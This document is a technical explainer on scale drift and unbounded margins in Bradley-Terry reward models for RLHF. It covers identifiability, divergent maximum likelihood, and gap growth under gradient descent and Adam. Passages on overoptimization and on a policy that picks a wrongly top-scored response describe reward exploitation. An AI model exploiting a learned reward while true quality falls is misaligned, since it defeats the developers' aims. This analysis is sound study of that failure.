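# Unbounded reward margins and scale drift in pairwise reward models

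## What the scores of a pairwise reward model mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of the models' output. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides it into three steps. First, developers train a language model that can follow instructions. Next, they collect comparisons from people and fit a reward model to them, a network that gives a single number to a prompt and response together. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to make the language model more likely to produce responses with high numbers.

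A pairwise reward model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person preferred one of the two. The higher score should go to the response people like better, but the size of the scores is harder to interpret. If one response scores 6 and the other 2, the first might be much better, or slightly better in the opinion of nearly everyone, or the gap might only reflect a longer training run than usual. To distinguish these possibilities, we need to know which aspects of the scores the training loss determines and which it leaves free.

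### From one preference pair to a trained policy

Take a prompt asking how to sleep better, and two responses to it. An annotator reads both and prefers the first. The label contains a winner and no number, so turning it into scores requires an assumption about how scores produce choices. The most common assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Every item has a hidden score, and the chance that the preferred response wins depends only on the score gap Δ, its score minus the score of the rejected response:

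P(preferred) = σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. Many papers call Δ the reward margin.

Training then looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. For a single pair this means minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = −log σ(Δ) = log(1 + e^(−Δ))

The network is usually a language model with an added linear layer, called the score head. Lambert describes this layer as reading the model's hidden state (its internal summary of the text) at the last token and outputting one number. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes the same design. OpenAI took a fine-tuned language model, removed the final layer that predicts the next token, and trained the rest to output a scalar. The network scores each response separately,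 and the two scores are combined only in the loss.

Once the reward model is ready, the language model becomes the policy, the thing under training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, state the usual objective, which in the notation here is to maximize

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

over prompts x and responses y that the policy π writes. The reference policy π_ref is a fixed copy of the model from before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the reference policy's: it is the average, over responses the policy writes, of the logarithm of how much more probable the policy makes them. The KL penalty keeps the policy near text on which the reward model has some chance of being right, because hard optimization against a learned score can raise the score while true quality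 falls (overoptimization). Note that the objective subtracts a divergence from a score. The weight β is an exchange rate between the two, and an exchange rate means little until someone fixes the currency.

### What the loss fixes and what it leaves free

Suppose a share p of annotators would prefer response A to response B. Over many annotators the average loss on this pair is

−p · log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) · log σ(−Δ)

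and setting the derivative to zero gives σ(Δ) = p, or Δ = log(p / (1 − p)). So the ideal gap is the log odds of preference, which is also how the InstructGPT paper reads it.

| Share preferring A | Ideal gap Δ | Loss on a pair where A won | Drop in that loss per unit of extra gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 1.1 | 0.288 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 0.105 | 0.10 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.010 | 0.01 |

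A gap of 2.2 means about 90% agreement, and a gap of 4.6 means about 99%. The last column never reaches zero. The labels from annotators who chose B stop the gap from growing, and if there are none (p = 1), the equation has no finite solution.

The loss does not fix the level of the scores, because adding 100 to the scores of both responses leaves Δ unchanged. Since the responses in a pair normally share a prompt x, the added amount can be any function f(x). *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that such an offset changes neither the preference probabilities nor the optimal policy under the KL-penalised objective. The optimal policy stays the same because f(x) shifts the average reward by the same amount whatever the policy writes.

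Statisticians who rank teams or products remove this freedom by imposing a constraint on the scores. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) recommends making the scores sum to zero, which minimizes the sum of their variances. Before starting reinforcement learning for InstructGPT, OpenAI similarly added a constant to the scores so that the responses its labelers had written averaged zero. A single constant for the whole model doesn't fix the offsets between prompts, so a raw score of 3 on a medical question may not mean the same thing as a raw score of 3 on a poem.

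Doubling every score does change the predicted probabilities, but the scale of the scores still depends on an assumption about noise. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) state that assumption in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. Each response has a true utility, each annotator adds a private bias to it, and the annotator picks whichever total is larger. If the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, the result is the Bradley-Terry formula. If the noise is s times as large, the formula becomes σ(Δ/s), where Δ is the difference in true utility, so large utilities with noisy annotators can produce the same probabilities as small utilities with consistent ones. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) makes the same point about a model with reward weights w and a choice temperature τ. Because the likelihood depends only on w/τ, multiplying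 both by any positive number leaves every probability unchanged. That paper separates the two by requiring the weights to sum to one. Ordinary reward modelling instead sets the noise scale to 1, which means that rewards are measured in units of annotator noise. If annotators judging the same responses were twice as noisy, every gap between scores would be half as large.

The reward gap that corresponds to a given level of agreement also depends on the shape of the noise. Sun and colleagues also consider Gaussian differences. With a standard Gaussian in place of the logistic, 90% agreement corresponds to a gap of 1.28 and 99% to a gap of 2.33. Part of the difference from the logistic gaps is a change of unit, but the ratio of the 99% gap to the 90% gap also falls, from about 2.1 to 1.8.

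The scale of the rewards comes from noise in the annotators' choices. Annotators err more often on close calls, so if the noise is logistic, their error rate shows how large the difference in reward is. Without noise, comparisons would give only the order, and any positive rescaling of the rewards would fit them equally well. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove the corresponding result for a general class of decision problems in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They stress that it requires unlimited data and exactly the right noise model. Real preference data fall far short of these conditions. As Sun and colleagues note, annotators typically compare each pair only once, so nobody observes a preference rate such as 90%, and the network has to infer it from similar pairs.

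A small gap between the scores of two responses may mean that they are nearly equal in quality, or that labelers only skimmed them. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that comparisons alone cannot separate the reward from how closely labelers were paying attention, or from their default habits, such as a taste for concise answers.

### A moving offset, uniform growth and uneven growth

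Researchers who report that reward scores drift may have any of several changes in mind, and the consequences differ a great deal.

The offset can change, which raises or lowers all scores for a prompt by the same amount and leaves the gaps between them unchanged. This affects neither the loss nor the best policy, although a plot of average reward over training may look alarming.

All gaps between scores can also grow by a common factor c. Each response then keeps its rank, but every predicted probability moves towards 0 or 1. The reward scale, for instance the standard deviation of scores over responses to one prompt, also grows by a factor of c. As Razin and colleagues point out, the variance grows by a factor of c².

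The gaps can also grow unevenly. If the scaling factor varies only between prompts, rankings within each prompt stay the same, but some prompts count for more than others in the policy's training. If the factor varies between kinds of pair, rankings can change. For example, a score might add 2.0 for correctness and 1.5 for tidy formatting, so a correct, untidy response beats a wrong, tidy one by 0.5. If the formatting component alone doubles, the wrong response wins by 1.0.

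| Change | Predicted preferences | Best-of-n choice | Best policy under the KL-penalised objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving offset | same | same | same |
| Uniform growth by c | more confident | same | as if β were divided by c |
| Uneven growth between prompts | more confident on some prompts | same | some prompts pull harder than others |
| Uneven growth between kinds of pair | distorted | can change | can change |

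(Best-of-n means sampling n responses and keeping the one with the highest score.)

Scale drift, in the strict sense, means growth or shrinkage of the gaps, uniform or not, that does not come from a change in people's preferences. It excludes a moving offset and some of the growth in any normal training run. Gaps start small, and the gap for a pair on which 90% of people agree should grow to 2.2 as the model learns. Growth beyond that point is drift. A calibration check can detect it by testing whether people agree 90% of the time on the pairs where the model predicts 90%.

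Published observations often don't identify the kind of change in the scores. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024), a report on aligning a Chinese chat model, describes substantial volatility in the score distribution during reward-model training and adds a penalty pulling the scores towards zero. The volatility could come from shifting offsets, growing gaps or both, and the penalty acts on both. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) uses a more targeted correction, dividing each model's score gaps by the standard deviation of its rewards to account for what it calls arbitrary differences in scale between models. Those models ranked more than 99.3% of their training pairs correctly, so the labels did very little to limit the gaps. Dividing by one number per model exactly undoes uniform growth but doesn't correct uneven growth. If a formatting component has doubled relative to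 correctness, that ratio is unchanged by the division. A bias in Bradley-Terry updates, described in *When Distance Distracts* (2025), could cause such uneven growth because it depends on how far apart the network represents the two responses.

### When a correct ranking is enough

Uniform growth in the scores is harmless when only their order is used. Sun and colleagues call a reward model order consistent if it ranks any two prompt-response pairs the way the true utility does. Equivalently, its scores are h(r), where r is the true utility and h is any strictly increasing function. They argue that order consistency is sufficient for optimization by sampling and for contextual bandits, which are problems where each situation requires one choice with an immediate payoff. The true order is not directly observable because annotators make mistakes. Sun and colleagues prove a bound showing that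 if annotators err mainly on close pairs, a model that agrees with nearly all of their labels will, with high probability, also agree with the true order.

Best-of-n sampling is the clearest case where only the ranking of the scores matters. Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model that ranks responses perfectly is always optimal for it. If the scores are multiplied by a hundred or cubed, the same response still has the highest score.

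Training a policy depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order, because it uses average scores. Suppose three responses score 0, 1 and 3. A policy that splits evenly between the worst and the best averages 1.5, which is better than always giving the middle response. If the best score drops to 1.5, the order stays the same, but the split averages 0.75 and is now worse. Order would be enough for an unconstrained policy, which would always give the top response. The KL penalty prevents this by keeping some probability on every response the reference policy might write.

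Trading off one prompt against another also requires knowing how much better one response is than another, because one network answers every prompt and an update that helps on one can hurt on another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no algorithm given only which response won can always find the model its developer would like best. They also tracked 100 validation examples during a run of direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. By the end, 27% of the prompts had a higher loss than at the start.

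Bradley-Terry scores give the size of the gap between two responses, but possibly the wrong size, because the gap measures how widely people agree on which response is better, and agreement is a poor guide to importance. Whitfill and Slocum compare fixing an obvious spelling error with fixing dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone prefers the fixed version in both cases, so both fixes earn a similar gap, though the second matters far more. Whitfill and Slocum also asked labelers how much they would pay for each improvement, on more than 25,000 pairs. A model trained on those amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on plain choices. A good part of that advantage is unsurprising, since only the first model had trained on the quantity being tested, but the spelling example does not depend on this result.

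The sizes of score differences also affect how fast a policy learns. Razin and colleagues prove that when a reward model barely separates the responses a policy is likely to write, training is slow no matter how accurately the model ranks them. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against several reward models and used a stronger reward model as the gold reward, a stand-in for true preference. One of the reward models ranked perfectly but had a reward variance of only 0.111. It raised the gold reward more slowly than models that ranked about 59 to 66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly, with variances between 0.314 and 0.630. They had first put all the models on a common scale, so the differences in variance reflect how widely each model spreads its scores among likely responses relative to its overall scale. Uniform growth in scores does not change this relative spread,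 so the result is not a case for inflating scores.

Accepting responses above a fixed score requires a stable offset and scale. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) names the lack of a trustworthy threshold as a key limitation of Bradley-Terry reward models and proposes ratings on a bounded range instead.

One response to these problems is to discard the sizes of the scores and keep only their ranks. *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) does this during policy training. It modifies GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean score and divides by its standard deviation. GOPO instead replaces the scores with evenly spaced values, from 2 for the highest-ranked response to −2 for the lowest. On a summarization task, the GOPO policy matched GRPO's final validation reward well before the end of training, and a language-model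 judge preferred that early version to the finished GRPO policy 52% of the time. This suggests that the discarded sizes held little useful information within a prompt, but the evidence is weaker because GOPO also changes the scale of the updates. With eight responses per prompt, as in these experiments, the evenly spaced values have a mean square of 1.71, compared with 1 for standardized scores. Choi and colleagues report that the larger updates make KL divergence climb more steeply, and they may also account for some of the extra speed.

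## Why maximum likelihood can have no finite answer

Minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss is maximum likelihood estimation, which chooses the scores that make the recorded preferences most probable. When everyone who judged a pair agrees, no finite gap between the two scores maximizes that probability. In most preference datasets, nearly every pair was judged by only one person, so there is no disagreement.

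### One pair, judged several times

Suppose n annotators judge the same pair and k of them prefer response A. The best-fitting gap Δ is the log odds of their votes, ln(k / (n − k)), so nine votes out of ten give ln 9 = 2.20 and 99 out of 100 give ln 99 = 4.60. With ten out of ten, the loss is 10 · log(1 + e^(−Δ)), which falls with every increase in Δ and approaches zero without reaching it. Statisticians say the estimate doesn't exist or, more loosely, that it is infinite.

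Unanimity among ten people is weak evidence of an enormous reward gap. If 90% of all annotators would prefer A, ten of them will all choose A about 35% of the time, since 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. When they do, the fitted gap is infinite, although the true gap is 2.2. With a single annotator, the fitted gap is always infinite.

Judging each pair more times makes the problem less likely, but having many pairs requires more judgements of each. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) bounds the chance that the judgements of at least one pair are unanimous. If annotators judge every pair of N items at least L times, and no true preference is stronger than 90%, this chance is at most N(N − 1) · 0.9^L. For 100 items, 116 judgements of each pair bring this bound below 5%.

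Public chatbot rankings can repeat comparisons on this scale. Sun and colleagues cite one based on more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models. In reward modelling, N responses typically come with only N/2 comparisons, so each response appears once.

### The graph of wins

When items meet several opponents, the scores can stay finite even if one item wins every comparison with another, because other comparisons can limit the gap between them. Ernst Zermelo studied the model for tournament results in 1929, more than twenty years before Bradley and Terry, and L. R. Ford gave the exact condition for a finite answer in 1957. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) states this condition using a graph with an arrow from the winner to the loser of every comparison. Finite scores that minimize the loss exist, and are unique up to an offset, if and only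 if the graph is strongly connected, meaning that however you split the items into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other.

It is easy to see why the condition is necessary. Suppose group I never lost to group J. Take any finite scores and add a constant c > 0 to every score in I. Gaps within each group stay as they were. Every comparison between the groups was a win for I, so its gap grows by c and its loss falls. Any finite scores can therefore be improved, and none of them is the minimum. (If the groups never met, the loss doesn't change at all, and nothing fixes the gap between them.)

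Conversely, if the graph is strongly connected, maximum likelihood has a finite answer. Suppose the gap between the highest and lowest scores grows without limit. Because the graph is strongly connected, a chain of wins leads from the lowest-scoring item to the highest-scoring one. Somewhere along that chain, a winner's score must fall without limit below the score of the item it beat, so the loss on that comparison also grows without limit. Letting the scores diverge therefore makes the fit worse. *ChoiceRank* (2016) proves the result along these lines for a more general model of choice.

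A single result can determine whether the maximum likelihood scores are finite. If A beat B, B beat C and A beat C, every gap between their scores is infinite. If C beat A instead, the wins form a cycle and all three scores are finite and equal. If a fourth item D then loses its only game, to C, the gaps among A, B and C stay finite, but D's score is infinitely far below theirs. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) gives the general rule. The fitted probability that one item beats another is strictly between 0 and 1 if chains of wins connect them in both directions, 1 if a chain runs only from the first to the second, and arbitrary if no chain runs either way.

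Under this rule, maximum likelihood gives no useful estimate for a typical preference dataset if every response has its own free score. The dataset's graph consists of disconnected arrows, one for each judged pair, so the estimated gap within each pair is infinite, and the data do not determine how responses from different pairs compare. Any finite gaps must come from the assumptions built into the reward model about what responses have in common.

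### Separable data

A reward model computes scores from features of the text, so training on a judgement about one pair also affects the scores of other pairs. In the simplest case the score is linear, r(x, y) = w · φ(x, y), where φ is a fixed list of p features and w is a list of weights. For pair i, let dᵢ be the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one. The score gap is then w · dᵢ, and the Bradley-Terry loss is the loss of a logistic regression on these differences with no intercept.

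Albert and Anderson settled in 1984 when logistic regression has a finite answer, and Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, restate their result. There are three cases:

- *Complete separation*: some w makes every gap positive. These are separable data.
- *Quasi-complete separation*: no w does that, but some w makes at least one gap positive and none negative.
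- *Overlap*: any w that makes one gap positive makes another negative.

A finite estimate exists only under overlap. Under separation, some set of weights u makes no gap negative and at least one positive. Moving from any finite w to w + cu, with c > 0, changes each gap by c(u · dᵢ). No gap shrinks and at least one grows, so the loss falls and w was not the minimum. If the separation is complete, every gap grows without limit as c does, and the loss goes to zero.

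Ford's condition is the special case in which each item has its own feature, so the feature's weight is the item's score. A separating u is then a list of scores, not all equal, in which no winner scores below an item it beat. Dividing the items between two different scores gives a higher-scoring group in which no item ever lost to one in the lower-scoring group.

A linear score can separate the training pairs whenever their n difference vectors are linearly independent, which requires p ≥ n. Let D be the matrix with these vectors as its rows. Then Dw = t has a solution for any list t of n desired gaps. If every entry of t is c > 0, every preferred response wins by exactly c, however large c is. This holds for any labels, because reversing a label only changes the sign of one row and leaves the rows independent. The score can therefore rank all the training pairs correctly even if the annotators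 chose at random.

A large dataset with few features can have infinite estimates too. Suppose a rare phrase appears in three pairs out of a million, each time only in the preferred response. Raising the phrase's weight widens the reward gap in those three pairs and doesn't change the others, so no finite weight maximizes the likelihood. *Bounded-memory adjusted scores estimation in generalized linear models with large data sets* (2023) reports infinite estimates in a probit regression, the version of the model with Gaussian noise, on about 5.5 million observations with 37 features.

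### An infinite gap in the wrong direction

The infinite gaps so far have favoured the response that the annotators chose, which may be the worse one. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) analyse this problem in *Iterative Data Smoothing* for a bandit, in which a decision-maker picks one of several options, called arms, each with an unknown reward. Each arm can stand for a response.

Three arms have true rewards 1, 0 and 0, and preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, so arm 1 beats each of the others with probability σ(1) = 0.73. The dataset compares arms 1 and 2 a thousand times, and arms 1 and 3 once. The fitted gap between arms 1 and 2 will be close to the true value of 1, with a standard error of about 0.07. The single comparison between arms 1 and 3 makes their fitted gap infinite, whichever arm wins. If arm 1 wins, the ranking is right but the gap is far too large. Arm 3 wins with probability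 0.27, and it then has the highest score of the three.

A policy that fully optimizes these scores always picks arm 3 and earns a true reward of 0. A KL penalty would not prevent this, because the penalty for always picking arm 3 is finite as long as the reference policy sometimes picks that arm, while the gap in scores is infinite.

Their Theorem 2.2 turns the example into a general statement. For any number of comparisons n above 500, there is a three-armed problem in which, with probability at least 0.09, the fitted scores do worse on new comparisons than the true rewards by an arbitrarily large amount of loss. The proof sends a share 1/n of the comparisons to arms 1 and 3 and the rest to arms 1 and 2. The chance that arms 1 and 3 meet exactly once is then at least 0.36, the chance that arm 3 wins is at least 0.26, and the product is just over 0.09. (Zhu and colleagues fix the score of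 the third arm at zero to remove the offset and then send it to infinity. The argument is sound if one reads it as being about the gap.)

The figure of 0.09 is conservative, because an infinite gap in the right direction also produces infinite loss when arm 3 later wins a comparison. For large n, the number of meetings between arms 1 and 3 is roughly Poisson with mean 1. They never meet in about 37% of datasets, and in another 51% they meet and the same arm wins every time. The fitted gap is finite in the remaining 12% or so.

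The theorem relies on strong assumptions. Each arm has its own unbounded score, so nothing learned about arm 2 affects arm 3, and training minimizes the loss completely. The comparisons also become more lopsided as the dataset grows, so that arms 1 and 3 are compared once on average however large n is. If the pattern of comparisons is fixed instead, the estimate converges to the true rewards, a standard result that Zhu and colleagues also state. The lopsided pattern is contrived for bandits with a handful of arms, but less contrived for preference data, where a larger dataset usually means more prompts and more responses, each judged once. Zhu and colleagues add that with more than three arms the probability of an arbitrarily large loss can approach 1. Their remedy replaces the hard labels with softer ones during training.

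### Near-separable data

If the model ranks nearly all, but not all, of the training pairs correctly, the estimate can be finite and still much too large. Suppose a model gives every training pair a gap of the same size c, in the right direction for a share a of them. The maximum likelihood value of c is again the log odds, ln(a / (1 − a)). For a model that ranks 99.3% of its training pairs correctly, this is 4.95. If the same model ranks 75% of new pairs correctly, a calibrated gap would be 1.10, so the scores are about four and a half times too large. Training accuracy sets the scale, and it overstates accuracy on new pairs when the model has partly memorized the labels. In practice the misranked pairs tend to have small gaps, so they add little to the loss and the scale can grow further.

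Logistic regression with many features inflates its estimates in the same way, and in that setting statisticians can calculate by how much. Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, simulated 4,000 observations with 800 independent Gaussian features. They set the variance of the true log odds to 5, so about 95% of the observations had a true probability between 1.1% and 98.9%. For preference data, each observation corresponds to a pair and the log odds to the true gap, and the recorded label contradicts the true order about 21% of the time. Even with this much noise and five pairs per feature, a ratio that a common rule of thumb counts as safe, the fitted weights scattered around 1.499 times their true values.

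This happens because 800 weights give the model enough freedom to fit some of the chance patterns in the labels. The features then look more predictive than they are, and minimizing the loss produces larger gaps. For a pair on which 90% of people agree, the common factor alone raises the true gap of 2.20 to 3.29, or 96% predicted agreement.

| Features per pair (p/n) | Fitted weights centre on | Gap for a pair with 90% agreement | Spread of fitted gaps on new pairs |
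|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | true weights | 2.20 (90%) | 1.00 × true spread |
| 0.1 | 1.17 × true weights | 2.57 (93%) | 1.26 × true spread |
| 0.2 | 1.50 × true weights | 3.29 (96%) | 1.77 × true spread |
| above about 0.33 | no finite estimate | infinite | infinite |

The last column follows from a formula in the same theory. Each fitted weight is the true weight times a common factor, plus random error, and both the factor and the error widen the fitted gaps. At 0.2 features per pair, the variance of the gaps on new pairs is 15.7 instead of 5, with 11.2 coming from the inflated signal and 4.5 from the error. The common factor doesn't change rankings because it scales every score equally, but the error can put the wrong response first. Dividing all the scores by 1.5 would therefore correct the average weight but not remove the error.

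Candès and Sur derived the boundary in the table's last row. Earlier work by Thomas Cover had shown that if the labels are coin flips, a large dataset is almost surely separable when it has more than one feature for every two observations, and almost surely not when it has fewer. Candès and Sur extended this to labels that depend on the features. Let γ be the standard deviation of the true gaps. The threshold for p/n is

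h(γ) = the minimum over t of the average of (tV − Z)₊²

where Z is a standard normal variable and the subscript plus means that negative values count as zero. V is a true gap divided by γ, with a positive sign if the label agrees with the true order and a negative sign if it doesn't. They prove the same formula for models with no intercept, which is the case that applies to preference pairs.

At γ = 0, the formula gives Cover's threshold of one half. For the variance of 5 used above, a numerical solution gives about 0.33, or three pairs per feature. The threshold falls toward zero as γ grows, so more consistent annotators make the data easier to separate. Sur and Candès find that, below the threshold, the inflation factor grows with both the ratio of features to observations and the strength of the signal, so more consistent annotators also make the inflation worse. Better labels should improve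 the ranking, but they make the scale of the scores less reliable.

The exact figures depend on the features being Gaussian. Sur and Candès also tried features that take the values 0, 1 and 2, as genetic markers do, and found the same factor of about 1.5. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) proves that a threshold exists for a wider family of feature distributions and for other noise models. The theory does not cover rare features. The regression with 5.5 million observations had one feature per 150,000 observations, a ratio far below any threshold in the table, yet some of its estimates were infinite.

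### From linear scores to a fine-tuned language model

The linear results apply directly to a reward model in which developers freeze the language model and train only the score head. Suppose the hidden state has 4,096 numbers, a common width for models with about seven billion parameters. Then 10,000 preference pairs give 0.41 features per pair, and the data should be separable if the true gaps have a variance of 5 and the features behave roughly like Gaussian ones. With 100,000 pairs, the ratio is 0.04 and the inflation should be less than 17%. Correlations between the features do not change the threshold, because any invertible linear mixing of them leaves the set of possible gaps unchanged. For a frozen model, developers can also use linear programming to check for a separating w before training.

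Most developers train the whole network, which changes the features as well as the weights on them. The non-existence result still holds. If some setting of the network ranks every training pair correctly, multiplying the weights of its score head by c > 1, with everything else fixed, multiplies every gap by c. Every pair's loss then falls, and the total loss goes to zero as c grows. The only assumptions are that the last layer is linear and unbounded and that the network is flexible enough to rank the training pairs correctly.

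Large networks come close to that flexibility, as the reward models with over 99.3% training accuracy in the previous section show. An experiment by Zhu and colleagues suggests that they also fit noise. The team took prompts and responses from a public dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue and sampled new labels from the Bradley-Terry probabilities of a reward model with six billion parameters, so the label noise had exactly the form that the loss assumes. Reward models with 125 million, one billion and three billion parameters still began to overfit after one or two passes through the data, and their loss on held-out comparisons rose. Inflated gaps probably explain part of the rise, but accuracy also fell, so the rankings got worse too. Accuracy held up much better on a second dataset, which consisted of summaries.

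If two annotators choose differently between the same two responses, the gap between those responses' scores stays finite however flexible the network is. Their disagreement does little to limit the gaps for other pairs if the network can adjust those scores separately. Collecting several judgements for a small part of a dataset would then limit the gaps there, but the other gaps could still grow.

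The inflation factors and the threshold do not carry over, because a fine-tuned network has no obvious value of p. If p were the number of parameters, nearly every preference dataset would count as separable, even one labeled by coin flips, and this would not indicate how large the scores will be in a real training run. Existing theory for neural reward models helps little with scale. Sun and colleagues prove that a network trained on fixed embeddings (numerical summaries of the text) predicts preference probabilities accurately as the data grow. Their proof assumes that the true reward is smooth and that training comes close to the lowest possible loss. It also measures error with a capped version of the KL divergence, because the ordinary one becomes infinite when the model gives zero probability to a choice that people sometimes make. An infinite reward gap gives the lower-scored response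 zero probability, and the capped version counts this as a limited error.

In practice, developers stop training after a finite number of steps, so the scores are finite. But if the data are separable, the loss has no minimum, so the size of the scores depends on when training stops and how fast the gaps between them were growing.

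## How training makes the gaps grow

Gradient descent lowers a loss in small steps, each of which moves the model's weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The size of each step is proportional to the slope of the loss and to a constant called the learning rate. How fast an already wide score gap grows therefore depends on how steeply the loss still falls at that gap.

### The push on a single pair

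The Bradley-Terry loss on one pair is log(1 + e^(−Δ)), and its derivative with respect to the gap is

−e^(−Δ) / (1 + e^(−Δ)) = −σ(−Δ)

Each training step pushes the gap Δ wider in proportion to σ(−Δ), the probability the model still assigns to the losing response.

| Gap Δ | Predicted chance of the observed choice | Push σ(−Δ) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 11.9% | 0.881 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.119 |
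| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 |

When the gap between two responses' rewards is already wide, each additional unit of gap divides the gradient that widens it by about e. The gradient never reaches zero, and only a label preferring the lower-scored response can reverse its direction.

To see how far such a weak push can carry a gap, take a linear score and one pair whose features differ by the vector d. A step with learning rate η adds η · σ(−Δ) · d to the weights, so it adds η‖d‖² · σ(−Δ) to the gap. Set η‖d‖² to 1 and treat the steps as continuous time t. Then dΔ/dt = 1 / (1 + e^Δ), and integrating from a gap of zero gives

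Δ + e^Δ = t + 1

| Steps t | Gap Δ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.0010 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 0.0001 |

At first, the gap grows by about half a unit per step. Later, each tenfold increase in the number of steps adds ln 10, or about 2.3, to the gap, and the loss after t steps is close to 1/t. The loss therefore looks flat on a plot while the gap is still growing. Between steps 1,000 and 10,000, the loss falls by less than 0.001, while the gap grows by a third.

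Fine-tuning a whole network changes the features as well as the weights on them, which makes the gap grow slightly faster. Suppose the gap is the product of two trained weights that both start at 1. Each weight's gradient is then proportional to the other weight, so the same push produces larger updates as the weights grow. After 10,000 steps the gap is 12.3 instead of 9.2. Growth is still roughly logarithmic, because the push falls exponentially as the gap grows, and this outweighs the effect of the larger weights.

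### Many pairs at once

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the same pattern holds for linear scores on any separable dataset. If the learning rate is constant and small enough for the loss to converge, the weights after t steps are

w(t) = ŵ · log t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training pair a gap of at least 1, and ρ(t) is a remainder that stays bounded for almost every dataset. The training loss falls like 1/t. The vector ŵ points in the maximum-margin direction, which makes the smallest training gap as large as possible for weight vectors of a given length. Gradient descent converges to this direction because each pair's contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially as its gap grows, so late in training nearly all of the gradient comes from the pairs with the smallest gaps.

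The gap on pair i grows like (ŵ · dᵢ) · log t. For the closest pairs, ŵ · dᵢ equals 1, so ten times as many steps add 2.3 to their gaps whatever the dataset, and more to all the others. In the very long run, the direction of the weights settles and only their length changes, so all the gaps grow in proportion. But the error in the direction shrinks only like 1/log t, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps. Over any realistic run, the rankings can still be changing while the scale grows.

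The theorem also explains how the loss on held-out pairs (those kept out of training) can rise while accuracy holds steady. A correctly ranked pair with a wide gap adds almost nothing to the loss, but a misranked pair with a gap of −c adds log(1 + e^c), which is close to c when c is large. For the earlier model, which gives every pair a gap of size c and ranks 75% of new pairs correctly, the average held-out loss is log(1 + e^(−c)) + 0.25c. Its minimum is 0.56, at the calibrated gap of 1.10. Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number leaves accuracy at 75%, but doubling them raises the loss to 0.66 and quadrupling them raises it to 1.11, well above the 0.69 of a model that answers 50% every time.

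Soudry and colleagues show the effect in an image classifier trained for 4,000 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 and the norm of the last layer's weights grew from 13.6 to 27.5, while the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. Soudry and colleagues advise developers to ignore the loss and use the error rate to decide when to stop training.

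A rule based on accuracy is sensible for a classifier, and for a reward model used only for best-of-n selection. It is riskier when the scores go into an objective with a KL penalty, because it does not limit their scale. A rising held-out loss is also not always harmless inflation. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues described above, accuracy fell as the loss rose.

### Adam removes the brake

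Logarithmic growth depends on small gradients producing small steps, but most language-model training uses Adam, an optimizer designed to keep steps from shrinking with the gradients. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of its square. It divides the first by the square root of the second, plus a small constant ε, usually 10⁻⁸. If every gradient becomes a thousand times smaller, this ratio barely changes, so the steps stay about the same size.

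Adam can widen the gap on a single pair much further than plain gradient descent does. Suppose the pair has one feature, with d = 1, and the learning rates of all the steps add up to 100, for example a million steps of 0.0001. Plain gradient descent ends with a gap of 4.6. If we ignore Adam's running averages, its step is η · g / (g + ε) for a gradient of size g. The gap then grows at a constant speed until it reaches about 18, where the gradient is as small as ε, after which growth slows and the gap ends at 22.8. At a gap of 18, the predicted rate of disagreement is about one annotator in a hundred million.

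*The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (Zhang, Zou and Cao, 2024) proves that, for linear scores trained with Adam on separable data with ε set to zero, the training loss falls at least exponentially in the sum of the learning rates. If the learning rate decays like 1/√t, every gap therefore grows at least in proportion to √t, compared with log t for gradient descent. The weights also approach a different direction than under gradient descent, one that makes the smallest gap as large as possible relative to the largest single weight.

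With ε at its usual value of 10⁻⁸, shrinking gradients do eventually slow the growth of the weights. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) shows that the size of Adam's steps doesn't depend on the size of the gradients until the gradients fall below ε. From then on Adam behaves like gradient descent, and the weights move a distance that grows only logarithmically with the summed learning rate. By that time the weights have reached a size of order log(1/ε), which is 18.4 for this ε, the same figure as in the single-pair example. Zhang and colleagues remark that practitioners seldom train for that long. In practice, then, ε doesn't protect against inflated scores.

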